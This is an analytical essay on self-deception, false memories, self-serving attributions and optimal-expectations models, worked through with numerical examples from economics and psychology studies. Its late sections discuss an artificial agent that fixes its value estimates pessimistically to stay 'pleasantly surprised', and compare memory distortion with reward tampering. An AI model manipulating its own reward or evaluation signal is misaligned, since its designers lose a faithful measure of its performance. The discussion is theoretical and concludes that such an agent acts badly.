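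In *Motivated False Memory*, Chew, Huang and Zhao (2020) ran a large experiment that compared people's memory errors with their preferences, including how impatient they were. People tended to forget negative events and to have false memories that favoured positive ones. Both types of false memory, which the paper calls delusion and confabulation, were associated with present bias, the excessive weight on the present that causes procrastination in Bénabou and Tirole's model. Forgetting negative events was not associated with present bias.

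This counts against Bénabou and Tirole's account. They assume that people can lose memories but not invent them, and explain forgetting as a remedy for weak willpower. If they were right, forgetting should have been the error most closely related to present bias. Chew and colleagues propose a model in which false memories, rather than forgetting, raise a person's confidence.

Inventing a memory of low expectations would be more effective than forgetting high ones. A person who can only forget their high hopes has no definite expectation to compare the result with, and if they are self-aware, they will be suspicious of the gap in their memory. An invented memory of having expected 30 would provide that comparison. But the false memories in this experiment made the past look better, and an agent trying to increase its elation needs to remember its old prospects as worse than they were.

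## Can an agent gain by deciding which outcomes its own effort caused?

An agent can also change its explanation of what happened without changing its expectations or memories. Kimball and Willis raise this possibility in a footnote, where they suggest that elation may respond more to news about whether a person's choices worked out than to news about things beyond the person's control. If so, people could raise their elation by attributing good events to their own efforts and bad events to circumstances.

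Suppose the prize worth 100 goes to the winner of a competition instead of a draw. The person has an even chance of winning, and preparation and luck each account for half of the result. News credited to effort has a weight of 1, and news credited to luck has a weight of 0.4. Someone who explains each result even-handedly then feels

$$25 + 0.4 \times 25 = 35$$

after a win and −35 after a loss, an average of zero. Someone who credits wins entirely to effort and losses entirely to luck feels +50 after a win and $0.4 \times (-50) = -20$ after a loss, an average of +15.

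In general, if $w$ is the weight on luck, and $s_{\text{win}}$ and $s_{\text{loss}}$ are the shares of a win and a loss that the person credits to effort, the average feeling is

$$25\,(1-w)\,(s_{\text{win}} - s_{\text{loss}}).$$

The gain depends only on the difference between the two shares. Taking credit for everything makes wins and losses equally intense, so the person gains nothing unless they also make excuses for losses.

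| How the person explains results | Feeling after a win | Feeling after a loss | Average | Average if losses count double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half effort, half luck | +35 | −35 | 0 | −17.5 |
| All effort | +50 | −50 | 0 | −25 |
| All luck | +20 | −20 | 0 | −10 |
| Wins effort, losses luck | +50 | −20 | +15 | +5 |

The weights in this example are invented, and Kimball and Willis give no evidence that elation works this way. But it would make sense if, as they suspect, elation helps people learn from what went right, because that learning is most useful for outcomes people can influence.

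### Learning from one's own excuses

The self-serving person has a problem if they keep track of their explanations. By their own account, effort brings them +50 in half of their competitions and nothing in the rest, an average of +25, while luck brings them −25 on average. An agent with rational expectations would notice these averages and start to expect them.

The person still expects 50 from the next competition, but now attributes this to good preparation offset by bad luck. If they win and credit effort with the full 50, that is only 25 more than they expected from effort. They credit luck with nothing, which is 25 better than they expected from luck, so they feel 25 + 0.4 × 25 = 35. By the same reasoning, they feel −35 after a loss. Their average feeling is zero again, even though they still make the same excuses.

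So the agent gains only if it doesn't learn from its own explanations. People who really believe they are talented and unlucky have no reason to be surprised by their talent or their bad luck.

Taking credit for a win can also raise people's hopes for the next result, but later disappointment offsets the pleasure of higher hopes, and people may also make worse decisions in the meantime. The lasting gain comes from feeling wins at full strength and losses at reduced strength.

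### How people explain their results

People do tend to explain their results in this way. *Is There a Universal Positivity Bias in Attributions?* (Mezulis, Abramson and colleagues, 2004) combined 503 effect sizes from 266 studies. People gave explanations for good events that were more internal (about themselves rather than the situation), stable (lasting) and global (affecting many parts of life) than their explanations for bad events. The average difference was 0.96 standard deviations, which is large for psychology. The bias varied in size with age and was smaller in Asian samples than in Western ones.

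This measure doesn't isolate effort. "I'm clever" is an internal, stable and global explanation, while "I worked hard this week" is internal but neither stable nor global. Some people may also make excuses they don't believe in order to impress others.

Sport provides evidence from results that matter to people. In *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Self-Serving Attribution Biases*, Allen, Robson and colleagues (2019) combined 40 estimates and found a difference of 0.62 standard deviations between how athletes explained their own successes and failures. The difference was almost the same (0.63) when athletes explained their team's results by factors inside or outside the team. It was only 0.28 for how much personal responsibility they took for the team's results, but that figure is based on just four estimates. Allen and colleagues also found signs of publication bias, so the true differences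 may be smaller.

### When blaming circumstances is reasonable

A self-serving explanation can be correct. People usually try to succeed, so they expect their effort to produce success, and a failure suggests that something got in the way. For example, a good archer who misses has more reason than a beginner to suspect the wind.

*Blaming luck, claiming skill* (Okamoto, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) tested how much of the bias comes from people's opinion of their own ability. Players had 800 milliseconds to hit a cartoon mole on a touchscreen. In some periods, positive feedback depended on how close they came to the centre of the mole, and in others it was random. The rule changed without warning, every 28 trials on average. After each trial, players said whether they thought the feedback reflected skill or chance. The 51 players in the main analysis chose "skill" more often after positive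 feedback than after negative feedback.

A player could do this while reasoning perfectly. Suppose they think the two rules are equally likely and believe that they hit the target zone 80% of the time. Random feedback is positive half the time. The probability that positive feedback reflects skill is then

$$\frac{0.8}{0.8+0.5} = 62\%,$$

while for negative feedback it is only $0.2/(0.2+0.5) = 29\%$. The only possible mistake is the belief in an 80% hit rate.

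That belief would have been wrong in this game. Okamoto and colleagues set each player's target zone so that the player would hit it about half the time, and players got positive feedback on 56% of the skill trials. At that rate the correct probabilities are 53% and 47%. According to the model that best fitted their answers, players thought the target zone reached almost twice as far from the centre as it did. When the researchers corrected this belief in simulations, the bias disappeared in the random periods and shrank in the skill periods. Positive feedback also had some effect of its own, so inflated self-belief seems to be the main cause but not the only one.

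This source of bias adds little elation, because people who overestimate their ability expect to succeed more often. Their successes therefore surprise them less, and their failures surprise them more.

*Causal Inference About Good and Bad Outcomes* (Dorfman, Bhui and colleagues, 2019) reports two experiments, with 80 and 255 participants, in which hidden agents could interfere with the results of people's choices. Participants therefore had a legitimate reason to attribute some results to something other than their own choices. They learned less from bad results than from good ones when they knew that the agent tended to make results worse, and less from good results when they knew that it tended to improve them. Dorfman and colleagues had predicted both patterns from a model of a rational observer.

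The reversal is hard to explain as self-flattery, because people who wanted to think well of themselves would have discounted bad results in both cases. But participants knew what kind of interference to expect, whereas in ordinary life people have to guess and can more easily choose a convenient explanation.

Suppose your choice would pay off 70% of the time, but a saboteur spoils 30% of all results. You win 49% of the time and lose 51%, and the saboteur causes 59% of your losses. You are right to discount your losses and take your wins at face value. If you credit each result to its apparent cause, using the weights from the competition, you feel +51 after a win, −19.6 after a sabotaged loss, and −49 after a loss that was your own fault. The average is +8.8, so accurate blame seems to raise your elation without requiring you to believe anything false.

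However, this calculation leaves out some good luck. Your expectation is 49 before you know whether the saboteur will interfere. If he doesn't, it rises to 70, which is 21 units of good news that you did nothing to earn. Counting this changes the result:

| What happens | How often | News about luck | News about your choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saboteur interferes | 30% | −49 | 0 |
| No interference, and the choice pays off | 49% | +21 | +30 |
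| No interference, and the choice fails | 21% | +21 | −70 |
| Average | | 0 | 0 |

Each kind of news now averages zero, so the weights the person gives them don't matter. Kimball and Willis don't specify which calculation elation follows. If people notice bad luck when it happens but overlook the bad luck they were spared, even someone with accurate beliefs could gain.

### Do excuses protect people's self-image?

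In *Causal attributions shape the formation of novel ability self-beliefs*, Mayer, Schröder and colleagues (2026) asked students to estimate quantities such as the heights of houses and gave them made-up rankings against other students. In some categories, they told the students that the computer might have altered the rankings, and asked after each ranking whether it had. The 64 students in the analysis were more likely to say the computer had altered a ranking when it was worse than they had expected.

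Students changed their opinion of their own ability about half as much when they thought the computer had interfered. But they also learned faster from disappointing rankings in general. The typical student moved their expectation 24% of the way toward a ranking that was worse than expected, and 11% of the way toward one that was better. A ranking 20 points below expectations would therefore lower their expectation by about 4.8 points if they thought it was genuine, and by about 2.4 if they blamed the computer. A ranking 20 points above expectations would raise it by 2.2 points if they took credit for it, which is about the size of the drop after a bad ranking they blamed on the computer.

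The excuses evidently did not stop these students from forming low opinions of themselves. The excuses might still have softened each disappointment, as the manipulation requires, but Mayer and colleagues measured expectations, not momentary happiness. Students with lower self-esteem made fewer self-serving excuses than others. The study found no clear link between this bias and symptoms of depression, although earlier research had reported one. Such correlations can't show whether excuses improve people's mood or a better mood leads people to make more excuses.

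Beliefs about ability and explanations of results also affect each other, as Zamfir and Dayan (2022) found in *Interactions between attributions and beliefs at trial-by-trial level* by repeatedly asking people playing an online game of skill about both. Someone who credits a win to skill can more easily blame the next loss on something else, because a loss is now less consistent with their belief in their ability. This may be why people don't notice how many excuses they have made.

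But people do not always learn according to their explanations. *The rational use of causal inference to guide reinforcement learning* describes an experiment with hidden agents and 90 participants, who were children, adolescents and adults. It reports that children attributed more results to the agents than the older participants did, but relied less on those attributions when learning. An agent that kept its explanations separate from its learning in this way might enjoy them without distorting its forecasts.

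### Denying effort to prove a talent

Effort is sometimes a less flattering explanation for success than talent. A student who gets top marks after a month of study has weaker evidence of talent than one who gets them without studying. People who want to believe they have a lasting quality such as talent therefore have a reason to overlook how hard they tried.

Quattrone and Tversky (*Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, 1984) asked 38 undergraduates to hold a forearm in cold circulating water before and after exercise. According to PsyBlog's *Self-Deception In Psychology* (2023), the students thought the study was about athletics, and the researchers led them to believe that their tolerance of the cold was a sign of their health. They told some students that a healthy person could bear the cold for longer after exercise, and others that a healthy person could bear it for less time. The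 students' tolerance tended to change in whichever direction they had heard was healthy, although changing how long they kept an arm in cold water would not make them healthier.

Suppose that half of all people have a strong heart, and that 80% of them last longer after exercise, compared with 20% of people with a weak heart. Someone who lasts longer without trying should raise their estimated chance of having a strong heart from 50% to 80%. If a strong heart adds 100 units of lifetime utility, this news raises their expected lifetime utility by 30 units. But someone determined to last longer would have done so with either kind of heart, so they learn nothing about their heart.

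People may be unsure which of these descriptions fits them. Fernbach, Hagmayer and Sloman (2014), in *Effort denial in self-deception*, propose that people divide their belief between two explanations of an action, that they chose it freely and that something outside their conscious control produced it. They then shift their belief towards whichever explanation suits them. In the heart example, if $q$ is the probability a person gives to having forced themselves to last longer, their chance of having a strong heart appears to be

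$$\frac{q + 0.8(1-q)}{\left[q + 0.8(1-q)\right] + \left[q + 0.2(1-q)\right]} = \frac{0.8+0.2q}{1+q}.$$

| Probability the person gives to having forced it | Apparent chance of a strong heart | News |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | +30 |
| 25% | 68% | +18 |
| 50% | 60% | +10 |
| 100% | 50% | 0 |

A person can benefit even if they are partly aware of their effort. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that they forced the result still gets a third of the good news.

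Fernbach and colleagues tested this by telling women that their tolerance of pain indicated how good their skin would be in future. The women shifted their pain tolerance in the direction that supposedly indicated better skin, but their ratings of their own effort went in the opposite direction. A second experiment found the same pattern in a search for hidden pictures, where performance supposedly revealed self-control.

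We can learn more about how people could believe the result from the second study, with its effort ratings, than from the cold-water experiment. Neither study proves that people were managing the evidence. If you expect to tolerate more pain, it may hurt less, so you might honestly report little effort. That explanation works less well for the picture search, though expectations could also affect concentration.

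Vague feedback seems to make this kind of self-deception easier. In *Self-deception requires vagueness*, Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer (2010) ran four experiments with a dot-tracking task and concluded that people need some imprecision to treat a deliberate action as something they merely observed about themselves. A runner with a stopwatch has less room for this than one who only feels that they ran fast.

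Effort denial is another way for a person to raise their hopes, since their real chance of a strong heart is still 50%. The gain therefore lasts only if they never learn the truth or if they later forget what they had hoped.

### Self-signalling

Self-signalling means acting to give yourself evidence about the kind of person you are. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec (2010), in *Self-deception as self-signalling*, use this concept to defend the idea that self-deception can resemble one person deceiving another. They contrast this with the view that so-called self-deception is only biased judgement, with no part of the mind misleading any other.

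If the comparison with two people is right, the deceived part can become suspicious. Someone who knows they always force themselves to stay in the cold water learns nothing about their heart from staying in. They may still feel unable to stop, because taking their arm out early would look like a sign of a weak heart. So they endure the cold every time and get no good news, like the person who always noted down low expectations and could no longer trust the notes.

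### Managing the news

Decision theorists have a related dispute about whether a rational agent should choose an action because of what it indicates. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey measured the desirability of an action by how welcome it would be to learn that you were going to perform it. If $A$ is an action and $S_i$ are the possible states of the world, then

$$\text{des}(A) = \sum_i P(S_i \mid A)\,\text{des}(A \text{ and } S_i).$$

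The important part is $P(S_i \mid A)$, the probability of each state given that you perform the action. "News" here means a change in what you should expect, whether or not you feel anything about it.

In the heart example, suppose keeping your arm in the water causes 5 units of discomfort. If you treat your own choice as you would a stranger's, the desirability of keeping your arm in is $0.8 \times 100 - 5 = 75$, and the desirability of taking it out is $0.2 \times 100 = 20$. Keeping it in therefore seems better by Jeffrey's formula, although this has no effect on your heart.

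David Lewis objected that this amounts to an irrational policy of managing the news. He held that you should judge an action by what it would cause. Whatever the chance $p$ that you have a strong heart, keeping your arm in gives you $100p - 5$ and taking it out gives you $100p$, so you should take it out. The voter's illusion in the title of Quattrone and Tversky's paper raises the same issue. Someone might vote partly because their own vote is a sign that people like them will turn out, even though it doesn't cause them to.

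Jeffrey's defenders can reply that a self-aware agent would not treat its choice as evidence. Philosophers call this the tickle defence, after the feeling, or "tickle", that inclines someone to act. People with weak hearts presumably take their arms out sooner because the cold hurts them more, and you can feel how much it hurts before you decide. Suppose it hurts enough to suggest only a 20% chance that your heart is strong. Once you know this, your choice gives you no further evidence about your heart. Staying in is worth $20 - 5 = 15$ and taking your arm out is worth 20, so Jeffrey's formula now gives the same answer as Lewis's.

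The reply is convincing for an agent that knows what it feels and why it acts. It is much less convincing for people like those in Fernbach and colleagues' experiments, who seem to have misjudged their own effort, because they could still mistake a deliberate action for a sign.

The same problem affects a test that Kimball and Willis propose for their theory, which is to ask people how happy they would be to hear that each of two options had come about "with no action on their part." Kimball and Willis predict that people will choose the option that would make them happier. This should work when an option matters only for its effects. But hearing that you had stayed in the water without trying would be good news about your heart, while staying in on purpose would only make your arm cold.

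## What does the manipulation cost in worse decisions?

A false memory of having expected little from the prize draw can't affect the decision to enter it, because the person has already entered. But people also use their beliefs to decide what to do next. Someone who distorts those beliefs to feel better will sometimes choose badly, and may lose more from the bad choice than they gain from feeling better.

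### Small distortions are cheap

Suppose a person's output, after subtracting the cost of their effort, is

$$ae - \tfrac12 e^2,$$

where $e$ is effort and $a$ is how productive that effort is. The best level of effort equals $a$. If $a$ is really 1, someone who knows this produces 0.5. Someone who believes that $a$ is $1+d$ puts in effort of $1+d$ and produces

$$(1+d) - \tfrac12(1+d)^2 = \tfrac12 - \tfrac12 d^2.$$

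An agent that believes 1.1 therefore loses 0.005, while one that believes 1.5 loses 0.125, so a distortion five times as large causes a loss 25 times as large. Small mistakes lose so little because, at the best level of effort, a bit more work produces just enough to offset the extra effort.

Now suppose each unit of distortion makes the person feel better by $k$. Their net gain is $kd - d^2/2$, which is largest when $d = k$. If $k$ is 0.1, they do best to believe 1.1, which gains 0.01 in feeling and loses 0.005 in output. Accurate beliefs are best only if $k$ is exactly zero.

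Brunnermeier and Parker made this argument in general form in *Optimal Expectations* (2005). In their model, people enjoy what they expect from the future as well as what they have now. They choose the best action given their beliefs, so they can't enjoy believing that they'll be rich while saving as if they won't be. Brunnermeier and Parker work out which beliefs would give a person the highest average well-being over their life, given the true probabilities of what might happen. The person doesn't know that their beliefs are distorted, and they can't believe in anything impossible. For example, a lottery player can be sure that her number will win only if she has a ticket.

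The pleasure in this model comes from having high hopes, not from news. If an agent's feelings are proportional to news and it remembers its expectations accurately, later disappointment cancels the pleasure of higher hopes, so $k$ is zero and distorting its beliefs only makes its decisions worse. For $k$ to be positive, the agent must savour its hopes while it waits, or later forget how high they were. Lowering expectations to get pleasant surprises also makes decisions worse, because believing 0.9 loses as much output as believing 1.1.

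The best distortion can be large even when small distortions do little harm. In the example above, suppose the person enjoys the output they expect. Someone who believes their productivity is $b$ plans to put in effort of $b$ and expects to produce $b^2/2$, so expected output grows faster than the belief. If expected output has a weight of $w$ compared with real output, the best belief is $1/(1-w)$, which is 1.11 for a weight of 0.1 and 2 for a weight of 0.5. With a weight of 0.5, the person works twice as hard as they should, expects to produce 2, and produces nothing. By the model's standard they are still better off, with 1 unit of well-being instead of the 0.75 they would get from an accurate belief. If expected output counts as much as real output, as it does in Brunnermeier and Parker's own two-period example, no belief about productivity is too optimistic as long as that productivity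 is possible.

### Lottery tickets and opposite bets

Brunnermeier and Parker apply their argument to an investor choosing how much to put into a risky asset. If an investor with accurate beliefs becomes slightly more hopeful, they get noticeably more pleasure from anticipation and lose almost nothing by holding slightly too much. So if the asset is worth holding, the investor does best either to hold more of it than someone with accurate beliefs would, or to bet against it.

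In this model, it can make sense to bet the wrong way on assets that resemble lottery tickets. Suppose a ticket costs more than it pays on average and has a 0.1% chance of winning a huge prize. The sound choice is to bet against it. But someone who does that can become more hopeful only by lowering their estimate of the chance of a win from 0.1% to zero, while someone who buys the ticket can raise that estimate to almost any level. Brunnermeier and Parker prove that if utility has no upper limit and the prize is rare enough, the person buys.

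They also describe a market of identical people who could all avoid risk completely. An asset has a 75% chance of rising and a 25% chance of falling further. In the only equilibrium, 78% of people think the chance of a rise is 82% and buy the asset, while the other 22% think it is 38% and bet against it. Everyone therefore takes a risk they would have avoided with accurate beliefs.

In Brunnermeier and Parker's main model, any change in behaviour caused by a false belief is harmful. In Bénabou and Tirole's account, by contrast, procrastinators can benefit from overconfidence because it gets them to work. Brunnermeier and Parker's model also predicts that people will be more accurate when mistakes do more harm. Their examples are weather forecasters and people who set published gambling odds, whose predictions are very accurate. Zimmermann's finding that incentives weaken selective memory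 is also consistent with this prediction.

### Would anyone's choices reveal this?

In *Can Anticipatory Feelings Explain Anomalous Choices of Information Sources?*, Eliaz and Spiegler (2004) criticise a closely related family of models. The agent in these models cares about its beliefs but can't choose them directly. It can only choose its sources of information, and it interprets what it learns correctly.

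They show that two such people can want opposite beliefs and still make identical choices. Suppose one person's pleasure from believing that their chance of winning the draw is $p$ equals $p^2$, while another's equals $p^2 - 2p$. The first feels best when certain of winning, and the second when certain of losing. A hint that moves their belief from 50% to either 75% or 25% raises both people's average pleasure by 0.0625. The term $-2p$ doesn't affect the choice because no source of information can change a rational person's average belief. An economist therefore couldn't tell from their choices of newspapers, tests or advisers which of them prefers to expect a win.

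The model also rules out a patient who wants a complete medical test when she feels sure of being healthy but avoids it when she feels sure of being ill, even though this seems like an obvious case of protecting a pleasant belief. Suppose she is 90% sure she is healthy and prefers a complete test to any partial one. Terms like $-2p$ don't affect choices, so we can set the value of certainty to zero for both good and bad results, which makes a complete test worth zero whatever she believes beforehand. Now consider a partial test that usually proves her healthy but one time in eight leaves her only 20% sure. She prefers the complete test, so being 20% sure can't be worth more than zero to her. If she started out only 20% sure, she would therefore find the complete test at least as good as not knowing. The same argument works for any other belief.

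The model also fails to explain why someone would most prefer a newspaper biased towards their own views, then an objective one, then one biased the other way. A newspaper biased towards the reader's views prints welcome news more often, but a rational reader finds each such report less convincing.

Eliaz and Spiegler conclude that economists whose models let people care about their beliefs should probably also let those people misinterpret evidence. They considered keeping rational interpretation and making feelings depend on both the old belief and the new one, as theories of news do, but object that no choice could show how a person ranks the same new belief reached from two different old ones, because the person has only one old belief when choosing. This is a problem for anyone who relies on choices alone. Kimball and Willis also use surveys of how people feel, which could supply the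 missing comparison.

This makes theories like Brunnermeier and Parker's harder to test. It doesn't change the result that a small distortion of belief brings a gain proportional to its size and a loss proportional to the square of its size, because their agent adopts false beliefs directly.

### When the choice is all or nothing

The squared loss depends on being able to adjust a decision gradually, as with effort, but many important decisions can't be adjusted that way. Suppose someone has a job worth 55 units of lifetime utility and is thinking of leaving it to start a business that is really worth 50. They lose nothing by believing that the business is worth 54, because they stay in the job, but if they believe it is worth 56, they leave and lose 5 units. That distortion of 6 would be worthwhile only if it improved their feelings by more than 5 units.

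Over many such decisions, the loss can again grow with the square of the distortion. If the differences between people's options are spread evenly, doubling the distortion doubles the number of changed choices, and the average loss from each changed choice also doubles. But this doesn't much help someone who makes a single decision to leave a career. The untested people at risk of Huntington's disease made this sort of decision when they planned for children and retirement as if they were healthy.

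A person's choices can also influence what they want to believe. *Priors and Desires* gives the example of an optimist who chooses to go on a picnic and becomes more hopeful about the weather, which makes the picnic look like an even better idea.

Suppose a picnic is worth 100 in sunshine and nothing in rain, a museum visit is worth 55 in any weather, and the chance of sunshine is 50%. An optimist who chooses the picnic comes to believe the chance is 60%, so the picnic seems worth 60. If they had chosen the museum, they would have had no reason to exaggerate the chance, and the picnic would have seemed worth 50. Whichever they choose, they will think they chose correctly, although the picnic is worth 5 less on average than the museum.

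A pessimist may instead keep switching between options. Suppose the chance of sunshine is 60%, which makes a picnic the better choice. Once the pessimist settles on the picnic, they come to believe the chance is 50% and prefer the museum. Once they settle on the museum, they have no picnic to worry about, so they return to 60% and prefer the picnic. *Priors and Desires* notes that a pessimist may have no best choice. An agent that seeks pleasant surprises by expecting less from whatever it has chosen is a pessimist of this kind, so it too could keep changing its mind.

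### When one error leads to another

So far each false belief has stayed the same size, but someone with one false belief may also learn the wrong lesson from their results. Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2018), in *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning*, study an overconfident person whose results also depend on something outside their control. They identify many situations in which learning about this factor takes the person further from the truth and lowers their performance.

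Suppose a shop owner's profit is

$$s + ae - \tfrac12 e^2,$$

where $s$ is the owner's skill, $a$ is the strength of the local market and $e$ is effort. Both $s$ and $a$ are really 1, but the owner is certain that $s$ is 1.2. At first the owner judges the market correctly and puts in effort of 1. The expected profit is 1.7 and the real profit is 1.5. Since the owner never doubts their skill, they conclude that the market must be weaker than they thought, with $a$ at 0.8.

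The owner cuts their effort to 0.8, which lowers profit to 1.48. This is still less than the 1.52 they now expect, so they lower their estimate of the market to 0.75, work less again, and so on. The process stops when effort reaches about 0.72. Profit then exactly matches what they expect, so they have no reason to question either belief.

| Owner's mistake about their own skill | Effort they settle on | Profit lost |
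|---|---|---|
| Too high by 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.006 |
| Too high by 0.20 | 0.72 | 0.038 |
| Too high by 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.080 |
| Too high by 0.30 | 0 | 0.500 |
| Too low by 0.20 | 1.17 | 0.015 |
| Too low by 0.30 | 1.24 | 0.029 |

A small mistake still causes only a small loss. But if the owner overrates themselves by more than 0.25, no estimate of the market can make their profits match their expectations while they keep working, so they give up and the loss jumps. An agent that chose its distortion by weighing a small gain in feeling against a small initial loss could badly underestimate its eventual loss.

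Underrating yourself is safer than overrating yourself. An owner who underrates their ability gets better profits than expected, attributes the difference to the market, and works too hard. Working harder makes profits depend more on the market, so a smaller error about the market can now explain the surprise, and the owner's estimate of the market moves partway back towards the truth. For similar reasons, *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning* describes the underconfident person's mistake as self-limiting and not very harmful.

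Blaming losses on circumstances, as in the previous section, may soften the disappointment, but a person who believes the excuse will act on it. They may leave a good market, replace a good team or stop trying.

*Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning* supports the theory. Overconfident participants formed increasingly mistaken beliefs about the outside factor, and letting them experiment and gather new information sometimes made the problem worse. So more feedback doesn't reliably correct self-deception.

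The theory does assume that people keep their high opinion of themselves. Lemoine (2018), in *Rationally Misplaced Confidence*, considers people who learn about their own ability and work harder when they feel more confident. If they think effort reliably improves results, they lose overconfidence faster than underconfidence and end up underconfident on average, whereas if they think effort exposes them to more chance, they end up overconfident on average. An owner who was willing to doubt their skill might therefore escape the trap, but people often make the excuse to protect their belief in their skill.

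### Mistaking surprise for quality

Manipulating elation can mislead an agent even if it has no self-image to protect. People learn what they like partly from how things made them feel, including how surprised they were. Gagnon-Bartsch and Bushong (2022), in *Learning with misattribution of reference dependence*, study people who don't allow for the surprise and attribute their elation or disappointment to the thing itself. In a 2019 draft, they give the example of a traveller trying a new airline.

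Suppose the airline's flights are worth 60 or 40 with equal probability, an average of 50, and that disappointments count double. A traveller who expects 50 feels 60 + 10 = 70 after a good flight and 40 − 20 = 20 after a bad one. If they treat the whole feeling as the quality of the flight, they will think the average is 45. They then expect less and are less disappointed, so their estimate rises and settles at 48. If the flights were worth 70 or 30, it would settle at 46, although the average is still 50.

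This matches Gagnon-Bartsch and Bushong's general result that loss-averse people who make this mistake undervalue things in proportion to how variable those things are, and tend to abandon things worth keeping. The traveller would switch to a rival airline whose flights were always worth 49, and would also give too much weight to their most recent flights.

Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch found the same mistake in experiments with real work (*Reference Dependence and Attribution Bias*, 2023). Participants tried two unfamiliar tasks, one more unpleasant than the other. Some then got one of the tasks by chance, while others had known in advance which one they would get. Hours later, the experimenters asked how willing they were to do that task again. Compared with people who had known which task was coming, those who got the less unpleasant task by chance were more willing to repeat it, and those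 who got the more unpleasant one by chance were less willing. The tasks were the same, so the surprise must have affected how people remembered them.

This matters for anyone who manipulates their memory to feel elated. Suppose the traveller's feelings are proportional to news and they always remember expecting 20 less than they did. At first, an average flight worth 50 brings 20 units of elation. If they mistake the elation for part of the flight's quality, their estimate of the airline rises until it reaches 60. They then remember having expected 40, so an average flight brings only 10 units of elation, and the total of 60 matches their estimate. They get half the elation they hoped for, and they would turn down a better airline whose flights were worth 58.

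### An agent that is always pleasantly surprised

Daswani and Leike describe what happens when an artificial agent takes low expectations to the limit. Its happiness is the prediction error, so it could make itself happier by changing its learning method to be systematically pessimistic. Suppose it fixes its value estimate at some number $c$ in every situation and never updates it. Its happiness at each step is then

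$$r_t + \gamma c - c = r_t - (1-\gamma)c.$$

If $r_{\min}$ is the lowest reward it can get, this is always positive as long as

$$c < \frac{r_{\min}}{1-\gamma}.$$

The right side is the total discounted reward the agent would get if every reward were the lowest possible. An agent that expects less than this is pleasantly surprised by everything. With rewards between 0 and 1, a discount factor of 0.9 and $c$ at −10, its happiness is never below 1.

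But Daswani and Leike point out that such an agent "would not actually take any sensible actions." A learning agent uses its value estimates to decide which situations to seek or avoid, and this agent's estimates are all the same. If it could predict its next reward, it could still choose a larger one over a smaller one, but it would ignore everything that came afterwards.

Switching to this estimate wouldn't bring a net gain in happiness either, if the agent began with accurate expectations. Suppose it gets a reward of 0.5 at every step, so that the correct estimate is 5. In the step when it replaces 5 with −10, its happiness is $0.5 - 9 - 5 = -13.5$. Its happiness at every later step is +1.5, which totals +13.5 after discounting. The initial dismay cancels the later surprises, as it does for people who lower their expectations before an exam. The agent gains only if it had the low estimate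 from the start, or if the dismay doesn't count.

Less extreme pessimism can do harm without making an agent happier. In one of Daswani and Leike's examples, an agent can stay where it is for a reward of 0, or lose 1 by moving to a place where it can get 2 at every step. A slightly pessimistic agent thinks moving is worth slightly less than staying, so it never moves and never finds out that it was wrong. Its reward and happiness both stay at zero. A slightly optimistic agent moves, is unhappy for one step, and is then happy for many steps while its estimate catches up, though Daswani and Leike hesitate to call it happier overall.

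The agents in these examples make worse decisions because they use the same estimate to choose actions and to judge results. An agent that chose actions using an accurate estimate and judged the results against a separate, lower one could be pleasantly surprised and still act sensibly. A person who has high expectations and later remembers them as low does roughly this, as long as the false memory doesn't influence their next choice.

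### Misjudging how long feelings last

An agent that manages its feelings also needs to know how quickly they fade. Mistakes about how quickly they fade don't affect the choices of the agent in Proposition 2. Kimball and Willis say some harm is likely when elation isn't proportional to news, but they don't know how much.

Suppose a person must choose between the prize draw and a certain gift worth 42. Losses count double, and each unit of feeling is worth 0.1 units of utility per period. This example leaves out the feedback from valuing elation. The feeling about the result averages −25. If it lasts one period, it lowers the value of the draw from 50 to 47.5, and the person should enter. But if they wrongly expect it to last four periods, they value the draw at only 40 and take the gift, which loses them 5.5 units. With proportional feelings, the average would be zero however long the feeling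 lasted, and the person would enter either way.

Kimball and Willis also point out that when people pursue happiness instead of lifetime utility, overestimating how long feelings last pushes them towards the choices that lifetime utility would recommend. The mistake makes them attribute too much of their happiness to news and too little to baseline mood, so they give more weight to news, which reflects how well their whole life is going.

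If memory is imperfect, people may also put too much or too little effort into managing it. Suppose that remembering an expectation as $m$ units lower than it was takes effort that reduces utility by $m^2/100$, and that each unit adds 0.1 to utility for every period the elation lasts. If elation lasts one period, it is best to lower the memory by 5, for a net gain of 0.25. Someone who wrongly thinks it lasts two periods will lower the memory by 10, and the effort will cancel the whole gain. Someone who thinks it lasts three periods will lower it by 15 and end up 0.75 worse off than if they had left their memory alone.

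As Kimball and Willis say, the seriousness of this problem depends on how far people can manipulate their memories. Even someone who badly overestimates how long elation lasts will gain 0.24 if diaries and talkative friends prevent them from lowering the memory by more than 6.

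## Is this the same thing as reward tampering?

Suppose the person in the prize draw spends 2 units of effort on distorting their memory, so that they later remember expecting 30 instead of 50. They feel better about the result, but the prize is the same and they have lost the effort. Whether this counts as a gain depends on how welfare is measured. Designers of artificial agents face a similar question when deciding what an agent should maximise.

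### Three standards of gain

The three standards are Kahneman's sum of momentary happiness, lifetime utility without elation, and lifetime utility plus elation weighted by $\theta$.

The table applies these standards to four ways of trying to feel better. It sets $\theta$ at 0.2, lets elation last one period, and leaves out the feedback from valuing elation. Any loss is also bad news, so it lowers elation by the same amount. The drug in the last row produces 60 units of elation directly and does 20 units of harm to the person's health.

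| What the person does | Sum of happiness | Lifetime utility without elation | Lifetime utility with elation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expects 30 instead of 50 before the draw | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hears good news gradually, with diminishing sensitivity | +20.3 | 0 | +4.1 |
| Remembers expecting 30 instead of 50 | +18 | −2 | +1.6 |
| Takes the drug | +40 | −20 | −12 |

The drug is the best of the four by Kahneman's standard, but it is the worst by lifetime utility unless a person values a unit of elation at more than half a unit of anything else. The false memory increases lifetime utility only for people who give elation a weight of more than about 0.11.

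Kimball and Willis say that choosing between happiness and lifetime utility means deciding which judgements to trust. Lifetime utility relies on the judgements people make when they choose, while Kahneman's sum relies on the largely subconscious judgements that their feelings express. Economists have traditionally trusted choices. Kimball and Willis think Kahneman's proposal deserves consideration, and that its strength depends partly on whether anyone can infer consistent preferences from people's contradictory decisions.

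Self-deception weakens the case for trusting feelings. Elation normally reflects a judgement that life has improved, but someone who has altered their memory may feel elated when it hasn't. A defender of Kahneman's standard could answer that good feelings are worth having even when they are mistaken, but then the false memory would be a gain and the drug would be a bigger one.

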